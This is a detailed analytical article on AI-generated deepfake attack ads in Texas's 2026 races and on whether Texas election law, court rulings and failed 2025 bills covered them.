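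Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, who studies how people form beliefs, told Axios that AI attack ads can be effective even when the audience knows they are fake. If she is right, a voter might laugh at the happiness tax but still remember Goodwin as the candidate who wants to raise taxes. Blakemore's defence does not address that effect.

The jokes were also awkward to answer. Talarico replied briefly to Paxton's ad, but if Goodwin had solemnly denied wanting to tax brisket, she would have sounded like the spoilsport in Patrick's ad.

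## Goodwin's criminal complaint and the 2019 Texas deepfake law

On Saturday, September 19, two weeks after Patrick posted the football ad, Goodwin filed a complaint and a sworn affidavit with the Travis County sheriff's office. "I did not personally do or say the things depicted in the video," she stated, adding that the person in it only appeared to be her. Leggio reported that she accused Patrick of posting it to deceive Texans, injure a candidate or influence an election, and called his behavior criminal.

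The posts were still public that day. Sophia Mirto, Goodwin's communications director, said they were gone by Sunday and that taking them down "seems like an admission of guilt". She added that Patrick had still broken the law and was still avoiding debates. Blakemore, replying for Patrick, said the ads were parody and came out before the 30-day window, but did not explain why the videos had disappeared.

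Mirto's inference is weak, because campaigns also withdraw lawful ads when the coverage turns bad. The timing does suggest that the complaint prompted the removal. Counting from election day, as Blakemore did, the 30-day window would not open until October 4, two weeks later, so the date alone was no reason to remove the ad that Sunday.

No news report, either before the election or in the month after it, has described an investigation by the sheriff's office, a charge or a decision to drop the matter. The complaint was only Goodwin's accusation, though the headline on Freemon and Dial's report, "Criminal complaint filed against Texas Lt. Governor Dan Patrick", could sound like news of a charge. To charge a misdemeanor in a Texas county court, a prosecutor files a document called an information, which must be supported by a credible person's sworn statement. Goodwin's affidavit could have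 been that statement. Prosecutors generally have two years to charge a misdemeanor, so in theory they could still act until September 2028.

### Who could have brought a case

A prosecutor in heavily Democratic Travis County probably could not have tried Patrick. Under chapter 251 of the Texas *Election Code*, a campaign offence is tried in the county where the defendant lives, or in Travis County if the defendant lives outside Texas. Patrick was a radio host and then a state senator in the Houston area. If he still lived there in September, the decision to prosecute belonged to a prosecutor in that area.

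The sheriff could also have passed the complaint to the Texas Rangers, the state's investigative police. Campaign offences connected with a race for state office count as "offenses against public administration", according to FindLaw's *Texas Government Code*. The Rangers' public integrity unit may look into such an offence after a formal or informal complaint, or when a law enforcement agency asks. LegalFix's *Section 411.0253. Public Integrity Unit* requires the unit to refer the matter to the prosecutor in the proper county if it finds reasonable suspicion.

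Few complaints get that far. The Rangers have led these cases since 2015, but they need approval from supervisors at the Department of Public Safety and usually from the local district attorney, according to the Texas Observer's *In Texas, Corrupt Politicians Face Little Accountability*. The department told the magazine that 600 preliminary inquiries had produced 55 formal investigations.

Goodwin also had the civil option of filing a sworn complaint about campaign rules with the Texas Ethics Commission, which can impose fines. No report mentions that she did.

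### What section 255.004 forbids

The law she invoked began as Senate Bill 751, written by Republican senator Bryan Hughes. It passed the Senate 31–0 and the House 141–3, according to the certificates on the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019), and took effect on September 1, 2019. Patrick, whom Goodwin accused of breaking the law, was the Senate's presiding officer as lieutenant governor when the bill passed.

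The bill added two subsections to section 255.004 of the Texas Legislature's *Election Code*, which until then dealt with campaign messages that misstate who sent them. A person commits the newer offence by doing both of these things with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election:

1. creating a deep fake video, and
2. causing its publication or distribution within 30 days of an election.

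The law defines a deep fake video as one made to deceive, in which a real person seems to do something that "did not occur in reality". The offence is a Class A misdemeanor, the most serious class in Texas, punishable by up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine. The section does not require labels, impose duties on platforms, or itself give the person in the video a right to sue or to have it removed.

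Under the statute, the state must prove an intent to deceive and also an intent either to injure a candidate or to influence the result. Goodwin's affidavit listed these as alternatives, saying that Patrick meant to deceive Texans, injure a candidate "or" influence the result. Almost any attack ad is meant to injure a candidate or influence the result, so the intent to deceive is what separates a crime from ordinary campaigning.

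The same person must also create the video and cause its publication. A supporter who reposts someone else's deepfake commits no offence under this subsection, even if he knows it is fake. A candidate who orders a video from a consultant is more exposed to prosecution, since Texas treats a person who solicits or helps with a crime as a party to it. In the passages Leggio quoted, Goodwin accused Patrick of posting the video but did not say that he had made or ordered it. A prosecutor would have needed evidence that he did, such as invoices or messages between the campaign and whoever produced the ads.

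The law does not mention artificial intelligence. The Senate's version required that AI create the video, but the House removed that requirement, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* for the House committee. The change made the law broader, because a film with a lookalike actor or a clip altered by hand can also qualify. It also means prosecutors do not have to prove what software a campaign used.

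The law's definition covers a false "action", and a defence lawyer might argue that invented speech is not one. The history of the bill suggests that speech counts, because the sponsor's statement in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2019) expresses concern about computer-generated people "saying and/or doing" things. The state's Penal Code also defines an "act" to include speech, though the Election Code uses the slightly different word "action". The argument would have helped Patrick very little anyway, because his ad also showed Goodwin sitting in a stadium and writing.

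### The two ads, element by element

| What the state must prove | Paxton's "King James" ad | Patrick's football ad |
|---|---|---|
| The accused created the video and caused its publication | Likely: the ad names his campaign as sponsor and ends with his approval | Publication is clear, since he posted it on X; no report identifies the maker |
| It appears to show a real person | Yes, a realistic Talarico | Yes, though the scene is more cartoonish |
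| The action did not occur | Yes: Talarico gave no such reading, although some lines are close to his own words | Yes: Goodwin did not write a list of new taxes at a game |
| Intent to deceive | Open to argument, and stronger for the conversational lines than for the mock scripture | Weak, because the jokes are so broad |
| Intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | Yes | Yes |
| Publication within 30 days of the election | No: it was out by September 8, 56 days before | No: he posted it 59 days before, and it was gone 44 days before |
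| The law applies to the accused | No, because he was a candidate for federal office | Yes |

Patrick's other ad is not in the table because no report describes it.

A case against Patrick fails because of his ad's date, and it would probably also have failed to show intent to deceive. Paxton's ad was the more misleading of the two, so the case that he meant to deceive is stronger, but the Texas law did not apply to the ad because of its date and because he was running for the U.S. Senate.

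The statute does not specify what the maker must intend to deceive people about. A court could require an intent to pass the footage off as a genuine recording, in which case Patrick's parody defence would have been good. A court could also accept an intent to mislead viewers about what the candidate believes. Paxton's ad looks worse on that reading, because it changed what Talarico had said about six biological sexes and delivered the new version in his voice. But many ads with no synthetic footage also misrepresent what a candidate believes, and a judge would worry about making misleading political argument a crime, so the narrower reading is more likely.

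Prosecutors usually prove intent from circumstances because written evidence of it is rare. Realistic footage and the lack of an AI notice would both count against a campaign. Including a notice would be good evidence that nobody meant to deceive viewers about the footage, though the Texas law does not guarantee protection to a campaign that adds one.

### Counting the 30 days

The window opened on October 4, nearly four weeks after Labor Day. Goodwin argued that the posts were already illegal on September 19 because in-person early voting was a month away and mail ballots would go out soon.

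Her argument depends on treating the first day of voting as the "election". Early voting began on October 19, so on that reading the window opened the day she filed. But Patrick had posted the football ad on September 5, so she would also have needed a court to find that leaving a video online counts as publishing it again.

Mail voting would have given her an earlier starting point. Federal law requires states to send ballots to military and overseas voters at least 45 days before a federal election. In 2026, that deadline also fell on September 19. If the election began that day, the window would have opened on August 20, and both Patrick's post and Paxton's ad would have been within it.

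However, the statute's wording weighs against her reading. It measures the period from "an election", and the Election Code treats early voting as a period before election day. Another provision in the same chapter, on the prices that broadcasters may charge for political ads, applies during the 60 days "preceding a general or special election". Goodwin's reading would make that period start earlier too, and stations would have to work out when the first ballots had gone out. Texas law also directs courts to resolve ambiguity in criminal laws outside the Penal Code in favour of the accused, so a judge who found the wording ambiguous would have had to adopt Blakemore's reading.

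She had a better case on policy, though mainly for people who vote by mail. The window opened 15 days before in-person early voting, so it covered every day of in-person voting, but some mail voters could fill in their ballots before it opened. Deepfakes can also shape opinion long before the window opens. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) quotes Zelly Martin, who studies communication at the University of Tampa, as saying that by the time the Texas law takes effect, "a lot of the damage is already going to have been done". Two bills in 2025, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 401* and Talarico's own *H.B. No. 2795*, would have removed the 30-day limit.

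### A video left online

Patrick removed the posts on September 20, so he did not face the harder question of whether the law covers a deepfake published before the window and left online during it. For example, a campaign could publish a deepfake on October 3 and leave it on X until election day. The campaign would have done nothing new inside the window, but people would be watching the video throughout.

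The text favours the campaign. The statute requires that a person *cause* publication or distribution within the 30 days, which seems to mean an act done in that period. Section 255.001, in the same chapter, forbids a person to knowingly "continue to use" an ad that doesn't state who paid for it. The legislature therefore had a phrase for ongoing use but did not include it in the deepfake provision. Texas criminal law also punishes a failure to act only where a law creates a duty to act, and section 255.004 doesn't require anyone to take a video down. In defamation cases, American courts generally treat an online post as published once, on the day it goes up.

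There is also an argument that old posts count. "Distributed" may describe how a platform works better than "published" does, because X delivers a new copy to each person who opens the post, and the account holder can stop that at any time. If old posts never count, a campaign can escape the law entirely by publishing on the 31st day before the election, and judges don't like to read a statute in a way that makes it so easy to evade.

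The campaign would probably win under the current wording. Its legal position would be much weaker if it did something new with the video after October 4, such as reposting it, pinning it to the top of its page or paying to promote it.

### Whether the law covers a Senate race

Press reports during the campaign treated the U.S. Senate race as outside the law. The Dallas Express' *Chatbots, Deepfakes, And Super PACs* described the law as applying "only to state-level races", and Digital Watch's *Deepfakes in campaign ads expose limits of Texas election law* gave the same account. The reports were right that the law did not cover Paxton, but they went too far in excluding the whole race.

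Section 255.004 itself has no such limit. It refers to "a candidate" and "an election", which includes city and county contests as well as state ones. The exclusion comes from section 251.006, which provides that the whole title on political funds and campaigns "does not apply to a candidate for an office of the federal government". Because Paxton was running for federal office, he could have released the ad on the eve of the election without breaking this law.

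But the exclusion refers to candidates, not federal races, and party committees, advocacy groups and consultants are not candidates. Read literally, the deepfake ban could apply to an outside group that published a deepfake of Talarico in mid-October. The state could prosecute an out-of-state consultant in Travis County under the venue rule that did not help Goodwin. Section 251.006 is headed "Federal office excluded", which suggests that the legislature meant a wider exclusion, but Texas courts may not use a heading to change a provision's meaning.

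Patrick's football ad raises the opposite problem, because a state candidate made a video that included Talarico, a federal candidate. If the title does not apply to federal candidates, it may not protect them either, in which case Talarico is not "a candidate" whom a deepfake can injure under the law. A prosecutor could avoid this problem by relying on Goodwin and Hinojosa, who were both running for state office.

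Federal law might block a prosecution over a Senate race even if the Texas statute allows one. The Federal Election Campaign Act displaces state law "with respect to election to Federal office". The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the act, interprets this as covering committee registration, financial reporting, and limits on contributions and spending, but not state laws on voting fraud and similar offences. A ban on deceptive videos does not clearly belong to either group.

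Federal judges have tended to read the clause narrowly. When Karl Rove's consulting firm sued over unpaid bills from Dick Thornburgh's Senate campaign, the appeals court that covers Texas held in 1994 that the federal act did not displace state law on who owed the debt. That ruling gives Texas only modest support, because a crime that depends on the content of a campaign message is closer to the running of a federal election than a debt is. No court appears to have decided whether the act displaces section 255.004.

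### Seven years without a known prosecution

No prosecutions under the deepfake provision have been reported since it took effect. The accusations reported in the press show how easily a case can lack one of the elements of the offense.

The earliest complaint under the law came within seven weeks of its taking effect. In October 2019, Houston mayor Sylvester Turner asked the district attorney to investigate an ad by his challenger, Tony Buzbee, about a city intern with a $95,000 salary. Turner said that Buzbee had faked a text message between him and the intern and doctored photographs of them, according to KPRC 2's *Mayor Turner calls for criminal investigation of Tony Buzbee* (2019). The ad was running on television and online less than three weeks before the vote, within the 30-day period the law covers.

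It was unclear whether the ad showed an action at all. Buzbee confirmed that the message on the screen was an artistic rendering, but said phone records proved that the mayor had texted the intern at 10:59 on a Sunday night. Turner's spokeswoman complained that the ad had also widened the mayor's nose, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Mayor Turner calls for criminal investigation of Tony Buzbee’s attack ad*. Buzbee called the complaint "pure silliness" and refused to withdraw the ad. Even Eric Devlin, a former prosecutor whose firm had examined the ad for Turner's campaign, told KPRC 2 that he knew of no law it broke.

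The 2019 act covers only video, so it did not apply to a 2024 ad that used a deceptively altered picture of Dade Phelan, then the Republican speaker of the Texas House. Andrew Cates, an election lawyer, told a House committee that such a picture was "not against the law", The Texas Tribune (2024) reported. He suggested that the committee recommend an update to the law.

### *Ex parte Stafford*

Four months after that hearing, the state's highest criminal court struck down another part of section 255.004. *Ex parte Stafford* concerned subsection (b), the "true source" provision, which made it a crime to knowingly misrepresent who sent a campaign message. John Stafford, a Democratic activist, had sent texts that appeared to come from Republican or conservative campaigns. According to FIRE, a free-speech group, he wanted to expose the political leanings of candidates in local nonpartisan races.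 After his indictment, he argued that the provision violated the First Amendment on its face, not just as applied to him.

The Court of Criminal Appeals agreed on September 4, 2024. Judge Jesse McClure wrote for six of the nine judges, and the Federalist Society's *Texas Court Confronts Misleading Political Communications and the First Amendment* (2024) sets out the reasoning. Because the provision punished political speech for its content, the state had to show that the provision was narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. The court accepted that Texas has a compelling interest in preventing some kinds of dishonesty in elections, but it found the provision far too broad because it also covered anonymous messages, pen names, parody and entirely true statements.

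The ruling did not affect the deepfake subsection, which remains in force, but part of the court's criticism applies to it directly. Both provisions require an "intent to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election", and the court objected that influencing elections is the essence of political speech. The state prosecutors' association, TDCAA (2024), quoted a further objection that the true source provision had no materiality requirement, meaning that the falsehood did not have to be important enough to matter to a voter. The deepfake subsection has no such requirement either.

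In other respects the 2019 law is more carefully drafted than the true source provision. It requires an intent to deceive, so it should not cover honest parody. It applies only in the 30 days before an election, when a victim has the least time to reply. The court complained that the true source provision had no exception for people who repost messages on social media. The deepfake subsection mostly avoids that problem because it covers only those who create the video. The true source provision also looked unnecessary because Texas had another statute against misrepresenting one's identity, while the state has no obvious substitute for the deepfake ban.

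The deepfake subsection could still apply to accurate words. If a campaign video shows a synthetic candidate reading real posts aloud, it shows an action that did not occur, even though the candidate wrote every sentence. A prosecutor would have to prove intent to deceive, but the uncertainty alone could discourage people from making such a video. Presiding Judge Sharon Keller, joined by three colleagues, worried about the same effect on parody and pen names. She argued that a court could not fix the problem by reading broad language more narrowly than the public would.

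Judge Kevin Yeary, the only dissenter, thought the true source provision was aimed at a specific kind of fraud, which the First Amendment arguably does not protect. His reasoning fits the deepfake subsection better than the provision he defended, because that subsection's definition of a deepfake includes intent to deceive. Since then, Keller and two other judges lost primaries to challengers Paxton supported, and they left the court at the end of 2024.

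Anyone charged under the deepfake subsection could challenge the law before trial, as Stafford did. A prosecutor who took up Goodwin's complaint would have had to defend the statute, perhaps for years, over a misdemeanor case in which the timing already didn't meet the law's requirements.

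## Texas bills that would have required labels or widened the ban

Texas legislators tried to change these rules in 2025, more than a year before the September ads. The House passed a bill requiring labels and the Senate passed one widening the criminal ban, but neither chamber voted on the other's bill. The legislature holds a regular session only in odd-numbered years, so the 2019 law was still in force, unchanged, when Patrick posted his ads.

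### The mailer behind HB 366

The label bill, House Bill 366, came from Dade Phelan, a Beaumont Republican who nearly lost his seat in 2024 while speaker of the Texas House. During that campaign, voters in his district received a mailer with a doctored picture of him hugging Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the U.S. House. The mailer also falsely showed him at a Texas House Democratic Caucus event, according to Hoodline's *Fake Hug Mailer Throws Austin Into AI Campaign Chaos* (2026). Anyone could have made such pictures with ordinary photo software, and the 2019 law did not cover them.

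Phelan won his runoff by 366 votes, the same number as his bill. "A deceptive ad could change 366 votes very easily," he told the House in a speech quoted in the Dallas Observer's *AI Jasmine Crockett Two-Steps With John Cornyn*.

### What HB 366 required

Phelan's *H.B. No. 366*, as first filed, would have required a disclosure in any political ad with an image, audio recording or video of a candidate's or officeholder's appearance, speech or conduct that "did not occur in reality". AI was only one example of how someone might make such material. The bill applied to everyone, without exemptions.

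A House committee narrowed the bill. Phelan and Darby's *C.S.H.B. No. 366*, the committee's version, applied only to people who acted knowingly and meant to influence an election. It covered officeholders, candidates and political committees, whatever they spent, and anyone who took payment to publish the ad. It also covered anyone else who spent more than $100 on political advertising in a reporting period, not counting basic costs such as hardware and bandwidth. It exempted online platforms, internet providers, broadcasters and billboard owners from liability for other people's ads.

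The Texas Tribune (2025) and FOX 7 Austin's *Political ad transparency bill passes Texas House* both described the coverage more narrowly, presenting the $100 threshold as a further condition for candidates and committees. In the bill, however, the word "or" joins the three groups, so a candidate who posted an altered picture for free would have needed a label, and so would a private citizen who spent $101 on flyers. A citizen who shared a meme without spending or earning anything would not have needed one.

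On the floor, Phelan added an exemption for superficial edits, such as changes to brightness or color. The Texas Ethics Commission would have set the label's font, size and color, so campaigns could not have hidden it in tiny print. Leaving out the label would have been a Class A misdemeanor, the same offense level as publishing a deep fake video under the 2019 law.

The final text was much stricter than the 2019 law in two ways. It had no 30-day window, and it did not require intent to deceive, so even an obvious joke needed a label.

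### The floor debate

Phelan's main argument was that voters "need to know what is real and what is not". He told members that the fakes had also made people in his district doubt real events. When Trump endorsed his opponent, some voters told Phelan they did not believe it. A label rule could help with that only if most campaigns complied, because otherwise voters could not treat an unlabeled ad as probably genuine.

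The opposition came from hardline conservatives. Andy Hopper, a Republican from Decatur, said that voters were already informed and that government should not be "a nanny state police force". Nate Schatzline, a Republican from Fort Worth, predicted that officials would abuse the bill "to put people in jail for political speech" and asked whether Phelan wanted to stop grassroots groups from criticizing politicians. Texas Policy Research, a group that advises legislators on how to vote, also recommended voting no, although it described the committee's version as more carefully tailored than the original.

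Phelan replied that the label was "nothing different" from the notice that already tells voters who paid for an ad. The label would have been a similar burden on campaigns, adding one more line of text, but the penalty for omitting it was harsher. Leaving out the "paid for by" notice in Texas can bring a civil fine of up to $4,000, but not jail. Phelan could have answered much of the criticism by copying that penalty, which would also have let the Ethics Commission enforce the whole rule without a prosecutor.

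The critics were also right that HB 366 had no exemption for satire. The bill could have covered even a hand-drawn cartoon of a governor picking a taxpayer's pocket, because it shows conduct that did not occur. The *Stafford* court had objected to the same fault seven months earlier. But when Schatzline warned about jail, he left out that a campaign could easily comply by putting a label on any joke it published.

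There is a case for including parody. Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told The Texas Tribune in early 2026 that many people scroll quickly and mistake parody for real content. She added that the makers of fake ads are too often "happy if they're taken literally". But a label can spoil a joke, and a campaign that objects to labeling its satire may not be trying to fool anyone.

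The House passed the bill on April 30, 2025, by 102 votes to 40.

### Three bills to widen the ban

The other bills dealt with bans, not labels. The simplest, HB 401 by Mary González, a Democrat from El Paso, would have deleted the words "within 30 days of an election" from the 2019 law and left the rest of the offence unchanged.

*S.B. No. 228*, proposed by Royce West, a Democratic senator from Dallas, would have created a separate crime. It would have banned political ads in which someone had intentionally used generative AI to create a "realistic but false or inaccurate" image or recording of a candidate or officeholder, if the result gave a reasonable person a "fundamentally different" impression than the unaltered original would have. The offence would have been a Class B misdemeanor, which carries up to 180 days in jail, and labelling the ad would not have been a defence.

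West's test suits a real clip that a campaign has changed, because a prosecutor can play both versions and ask what a viewer would take from each. The test is much harder to apply to a video generated entirely by software, because there is no original to compare it with.

The most developed proposal was Senate Bill 893, by Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, and Lois Kolkhorst, a Republican. The bill in Johnson and Kolkhorst (2025), *Texas Senate Bill SB893*, made four main changes to the 2019 law:

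- It removed the 30-day limit.
- It extended the ban to fake audio, and created a lesser offence for altered still images.
- It excluded cartoons, caricatures and anything else that a reasonable viewer would understand as satire.
- It let the person depicted sue for an injunction, a court order to stop further violations.

The ban on still images would have covered the Phelan mailer. A clear label would have been a defence for an image, but not for video or audio. A floor amendment added the audio offence and the right to sue to the committee's version.

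The injunction would have let candidates act without waiting for the police or a prosecutor, which the 2019 law does not. The Texas Supreme Court held in 2014, in *Kinney v. Barnes*, that judges may order someone to remove statements already found defamatory but may not forbid similar statements in future. A judge would probably have been wary of ordering a campaign to take down an ad before a full hearing, so the order might have come after election day, when it would be of little use to the candidate.

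Adrian Shelley of the advocacy group Public Citizen told senators that a deepfake can do damage well before the last 30 days of a campaign. In *Public Citizen Testimony in Support of SB 893*, he called the 30-day limit arbitrary and suggested that its drafters may have used closeness to an election as a sign of bad intent. He argued that SB 893 made the limit unnecessary by adding a requirement of intent to deceive. But the 2019 law already required this in its definition of a deep fake video, and the bill only moved the requirement into the description of the offence. Shelley is right about early damage, but dropping the limit would have made the law harder to defend in court.

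FIRE wrote that the first bills filed for the session did "little, if anything at all" to avoid the problems the court had found in *Stafford*. It cited HB 556, among others, which would have created another offence for "artificially generated media". The criticism fits HB 366 and SB 228 better than SB 893, which required intent to deceive and exempted evident satire.

### How the bills died

HB 366 reached the Senate on the day the House passed it. BillTrack50's bill-tracking page, *TX HB366*, lists "Received from the House" as the last action. The session ended nearly five weeks later, on June 2, and the Senate never referred the bill to a committee. The Fan 107.9's *Texas Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Political Memes and AI Generated Content* wrongly reported that the Senate had passed the bill and that it was on its way to Governor Abbott.

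SB 893 died in the House. The Senate State Affairs Committee, whose chairman, Bryan Hughes, wrote the 2019 law, heard the bill on March 10, 2025, and the full Senate passed it unanimously on March 24. The House referred it to its Elections Committee on April 9, the last entry in the bill's history on FastDemocracy, another tracking site. Talarico's HB 2795, which closely resembled SB 893 as Johnson first filed it, also died in the House after reaching a committee, according to BillTrack50's *TX HB2795*.

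The Texas House and Senate passed different reform bills, and HB 366 never reached a Senate committee.

The Senate referred West's bill to the State Affairs Committee on February 3, and it went no further, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2025). The 30-day limit is still in the statute, so HB 401 did not become law either. During a special session in July 2025, a member filed a bill with the same official description as HB 366, but Open States' *HB 142* lists no action on it after filing. The bill had little chance because the Texas constitution limits special sessions to subjects the governor chooses.

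Under Senate rules, the lieutenant governor refers bills to committees, and Patrick did not refer HB 366. He has given no known explanation. The Dallas Observer noted that he and Phelan had fallen out partly over Paxton's impeachment, but offered no evidence that this affected the bill. Hoodline, relaying The Dallas Morning News, attributed the bill's death to free-speech concerns. That is plausible, because a senator worried about satire could consistently support SB 893 and oppose HB 366. But the Senate held no hearing or debate on HB 366 where anyone could have raised the concern. There is also no evidence that Patrick was protecting ads he planned to run 16 months later.

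### The bills applied to the September ads

All four bills would have taken effect on September 1, 2025, a year before the ads came out.

| Bill | Main change | Effect on Patrick's football ad |
|---|---|---|
| HB 366 | Label on footage of events that did not occur | Legal only with a label |
| HB 401 | No 30-day limit | Its date would no longer protect it, but intent to deceive would be hard to prove |
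| SB 228 | New crime for realistic AI manipulation | Doubtful: cartoonish, and with no original to compare |
| SB 893 | No 30-day limit, wider ban, right to sue | Probably legal as evident satire |

HB 366 is the only bill that would clearly have changed Patrick's ad, though the campaign could have kept all the jokes. Patrick was both a candidate and an officeholder, the Election Code's definition of political advertising includes messages on websites, and the three people he depicted were all state representatives who had not been at those games.

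The bans in HB 401 and SB 893 would have helped Goodwin only in part. Both would have removed Blakemore's argument about the date but left his argument about parody, which SB 893 would have written into the law. Goodwin could have asked a judge for an injunction, but she would have had to show that the ad broke the law.

None of the bills would have covered Paxton, because none changed the exclusion for federal candidates. A prosecutor might have argued that HB 366 covered him as an officeholder, since he was still attorney general, but that argument is weak because the exclusion has no exception for federal candidates who hold state office. Without the exclusion, his ad would have needed a label under HB 366, and its conversational lines would have made a stronger case under SB 893 than anything in Patrick's ad.

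The Texas Tribune wrote during the 2026 primaries that the failure of HB 366, the label bill, had left AI in political advertising "a free-for-all". But most of the ads it reviewed came from U.S. Senate candidates, whom the bill probably would not have covered. It would have covered Kat Wall, a Republican running for the Texas House, who used deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping against her opponent, Angelia Orr. Texas law did not require a notice, but Wall's ad ended with a spoken one saying it was a parody made with AI video tools.

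### The 2027 session

When the next legislature meets in January 2027, Democrats will control the House and Republicans will still control the Senate (Cobler, 2026, *Bill filing begins for a divided 2027 Texas Legislature*). Members filed more than 1,200 bills on November 9, the first day they could (Ardary, 2026, *Texas lawmakers waste no time filing bills for upcoming session*). González filed 42 of them (Tammye, 2026, *First day of pre-filing in the Texas House*). It is unconfirmed whether she has revived HB 401.

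One early bill, HB 914, would make businesses tell customers when they are dealing with AI, according to 600 ESPN El Paso's *Texas Wants Businesses to Tell You When You're Talking to AI*. It does not cover campaign ads, and no bill covering them has been confirmed so far. Members can file bills until mid-March. A new label bill would need another author because Phelan did not run again in 2026.

Goodwin has named a transition team that includes former Republican senators and has said that senators will help shape the agenda, according to *Vikki Goodwin names bipartisan transition team with former Republican senators* (Gainey, 2026). She has made no known commitment since the election to seek a label law or a longer ban.

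If the Senate keeps its current rules, Goodwin could refer a House label bill to a committee on the day it arrives. But the Republican majority adopts those rules in January and could take that power away from her. A bill like SB 893 would have a better chance of passing, because every senator who voted on it in 2025 supported it.

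## Earlier AI ads in the same Senate race

By the time Paxton released "King James" in September, candidates and outside groups had been using AI in the Senate race for almost a year. Paxton had sponsored some of the ads and been the target of others. The earliest examples were cartoons. In a Halloween series, Cornyn turned Talarico into "Taxula", a vampire clutching a tax bill, and Beto O'Rourke, a former Democratic congressman, into a stitched-together "Franken-Beto". In December 2025 Jasmine Crockett, a Dallas congresswoman running against Talarico in the Democratic primary, posted a video of herself and Trump as babies, in which she accuses him of rigging Texas elections. The Texas Tribune found that the video had a synthetic-content notice on YouTube.

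### The primary: dance partners, a show dog and a crowd

On January 16 Paxton released a 39-second ad in which AI-generated likenesses of Cornyn and Crockett dance together at a honky-tonk, in the Senate and in front of the Capitol. The idea came from a remark Cornyn made to the Tribune in 2024, which the Dallas Observer recalled. He said it was hard to pass a bill without a dance partner, "so I offered to be her dance partner". Paxton's campaign mixed the dancing with real clips of the two complimenting each other. Tiny text at the end described the AI footage as "satire that does not represent real events".

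Crockett's campaign replied that Paxton was attacking her for bipartisan work on opioids, fentanyl and hunger, which most voters would like. Cornyn called the ad "pathetic" and said that people who see a phony AI ad will conclude that "the whole thing's phony, including the message", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *John Cornyn’s Campaign Uses Very Tactic He Called ‘Phony’ The Same Day*.

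Cornyn's own campaign released an AI ad within hours, attacking Wesley Hunt, a Houston congressman and the third major candidate in the Republican primary. For 30 seconds Hunt's likeness shows off a Pomeranian while a narrator repeats "that dog won't hunt", a Southern expression for an idea that will not work. The ad had no AI label. When the Daily Caller News Foundation asked about the contradiction, Cornyn's spokesman said the only phony thing was Hunt's claim to be a MAGA Republican. Hunt advised Cornyn to use more AI because "it makes him look younger", and said he found most AI ads "pretty entertaining".

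The Tribune dates the Hunt ad to Wednesday, January 21. The Daily Caller News Foundation dates it to a Monday just over a month before the March 3 primary, which suggests January 26.

Crockett's ad of February 8 is the main Democratic example, and it used AI to depict Crockett herself. It ends with her standing in an enormous crowd of supporters. The Tribune checked the image with Google's chatbot, Gemini, which identified it as made with Google's AI. Reporters also saw blurred faces and bodies away from the center. Google puts an invisible watermark in pictures its software makes, and if Gemini detected that mark, its answer is much stronger evidence than a guess from appearance. Crockett's campaign said that "hundreds of hours of real craft" and union labor had gone into the ad, but did not address whether it had used AI. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections*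 reported as fact that she had used it to inflate the crowd.

A fake crowd doesn't attribute false statements to anyone, but it may be harder to spot than a dancing senator, because big crowds are normal in campaign ads and the scene isn't meant as a joke. Of the main AI ads in this race before September, only Crockett's came out within 30 days of an election, but the state's deepfake law didn't cover her because she was a federal candidate.

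### The NRSC's video of Talarico reading his posts

On March 11, eight days after Talarico won his primary, the NRSC released an 85-second online video in which an AI-generated likeness of him faces the camera and reads his old social media posts. Most were from 2021 and about transgender issues, race and religion. In one, he wrote that "radicalized white men are the greatest domestic terrorist threat in our country". The committee had made a deepfake of Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, during the 2025 government shutdown, but none of its earlier videos had shown a lifelike fake candidate talking for so long, according to Dale in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Dale that the sound and picture were slightly out of sync but that most people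 would not immediately know the video was fake.

The posts were real, but the likeness also makes admiring remarks between them, such as "oh, this one is so touching". Dale found no evidence that Talarico ever said these. A person familiar with the NRSC's thinking defended the video, saying that "these are Talarico's real words" and that the committee had only visualised them, but had no comment on the added remarks.

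Those short additions matter because they make Talarico seem to stand by all of his old posts in 2026, when he was in fact qualifying some of his old remarks that spring. Someone who finds a five-year-old post can wonder whether its writer still agrees with it, but a viewer of the video has less reason to wonder because Talarico appears to enjoy every line.

The NRSC labeled the video. A narrator calls it a "dramatic reading" at the beginning and end, and the words "AI GENERATED" are on screen almost throughout, though mostly in small, faint type in a bottom corner. Farid did not notice them on his first viewing. Deseret News (2026) apparently missed them too, since it reported that the video had no disclosure. Sarah Kreps of Cornell was more positive, saying she thought the label reflected a new norm in which campaigns use synthetic media openly as long as they tell viewers. But if a forensics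 expert and a newspaper can miss the label, many people scrolling on a phone will miss it too.

Seth Chandler, a law professor at the University of Houston, thought the video was legal, including the committee's use of Talarico's likeness. "They are not falsifying what he said," he told a Dallas television station, according to The Dallas Express. His reasoning works for the posts but is less convincing for the invented asides. Farid thought that seeing a candidate read his posts "lands differently" from reading them, and that one could reasonably call the result deceptive.

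The NRSC released the video too early for Texas's ban to apply, 76 days before the runoff and almost eight months before the general election. If it had come out in October, the ban might have applied to a party committee, and a prosecutor could at least have argued that the asides showed an intent to deceive.

Talarico's spokesman, JT Ennis, responded that Cornyn and Paxton were "scared of James Talarico" and were making deepfakes to mislead Texans, though neither man had made this one. A community note on X (a correction that appears under a post) labeled the video a deepfake and confirmed that it used Talarico's real past statements. An experimental AI contributor had proposed the note.

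### "Love Shack" and the runoff

On March 17, Cornyn released an AI-generated ad against Paxton, set to a rewritten version of "Love Shack", the B-52s' 1989 hit. Paxton's likeness drives along with two women whose faces are hidden behind black squares marked "Mistress #1" and "Mistress #2". The lyrics place him in an Uber. Fox 26 Houston's *Cornyn campaign targets Paxton with AI-generated ‘Love Shack’ parody ad* links this to records from his 2023 impeachment trial, which showed that he had used an Uber account under the name "Dave P.", set up by the developer Nate Paul, to visit Paul and a woman with whom Paxton was allegedly having an affair. Paxton's wife accused him of adultery in her divorce petition.

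Paxton's campaign did not respond to requests for comment. The B-52s responded that they endorsed neither candidate, had not approved the use of their song, and had demanded that it stop being used "in this tasteless and illegal way" (Caldwell, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Is Taking Over Political Campaigns*). Cornyn's campaign would not say whether it had replied to the band.

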